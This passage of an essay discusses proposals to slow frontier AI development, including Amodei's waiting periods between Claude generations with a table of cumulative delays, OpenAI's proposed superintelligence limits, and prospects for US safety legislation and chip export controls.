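Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks developers should stop altogether and finds the offer hopelessly small. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. The table shows the most delay each waiting period could add over those generations.

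| Waiting period | Total delay over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's own rule | 12 weeks |
| 60–90 days, Amodei's proposal to Congress | 12–18 months |
| Nine months, the AI Futures Project's example | 4.5 years |

The actual delays would be shorter, because companies could keep using older models for research during each wait. Even the longest total is less than half the ten years Plan A is meant to provide. Amodei's proposal to Congress would still considerably slow a fast intelligence explosion, in which a new generation of models might otherwise appear every few weeks.

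Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. He is right that the delay is a substantial setback for Anthropic, and no single company can slow down for long when leads are this small.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay on the same day proposing limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. Reece thinks Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how far it gets ahead of people. Plan A would limit both. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI also wants common industry standards, so that companies that spend longer on safety don't lose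 out to faster competitors. Voluntary standards would help only if every serious competitor followed them, including those in China.

American law may change sooner than relations with China. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections, along with public concern about AI, have made safety legislation more likely. Amodei wants the government to have authority to halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. This is roughly the power the employees requested in their letter, and it would be a first part of the domestic regulation Kokotajlo now favours.

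Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten controls on exports of advanced technology. Beijing would probably see them as further attempts to hold China back, which could make it less willing to match American rules. But one of the bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, and those records would help inspectors find China's chips if the two countries reached an agreement.
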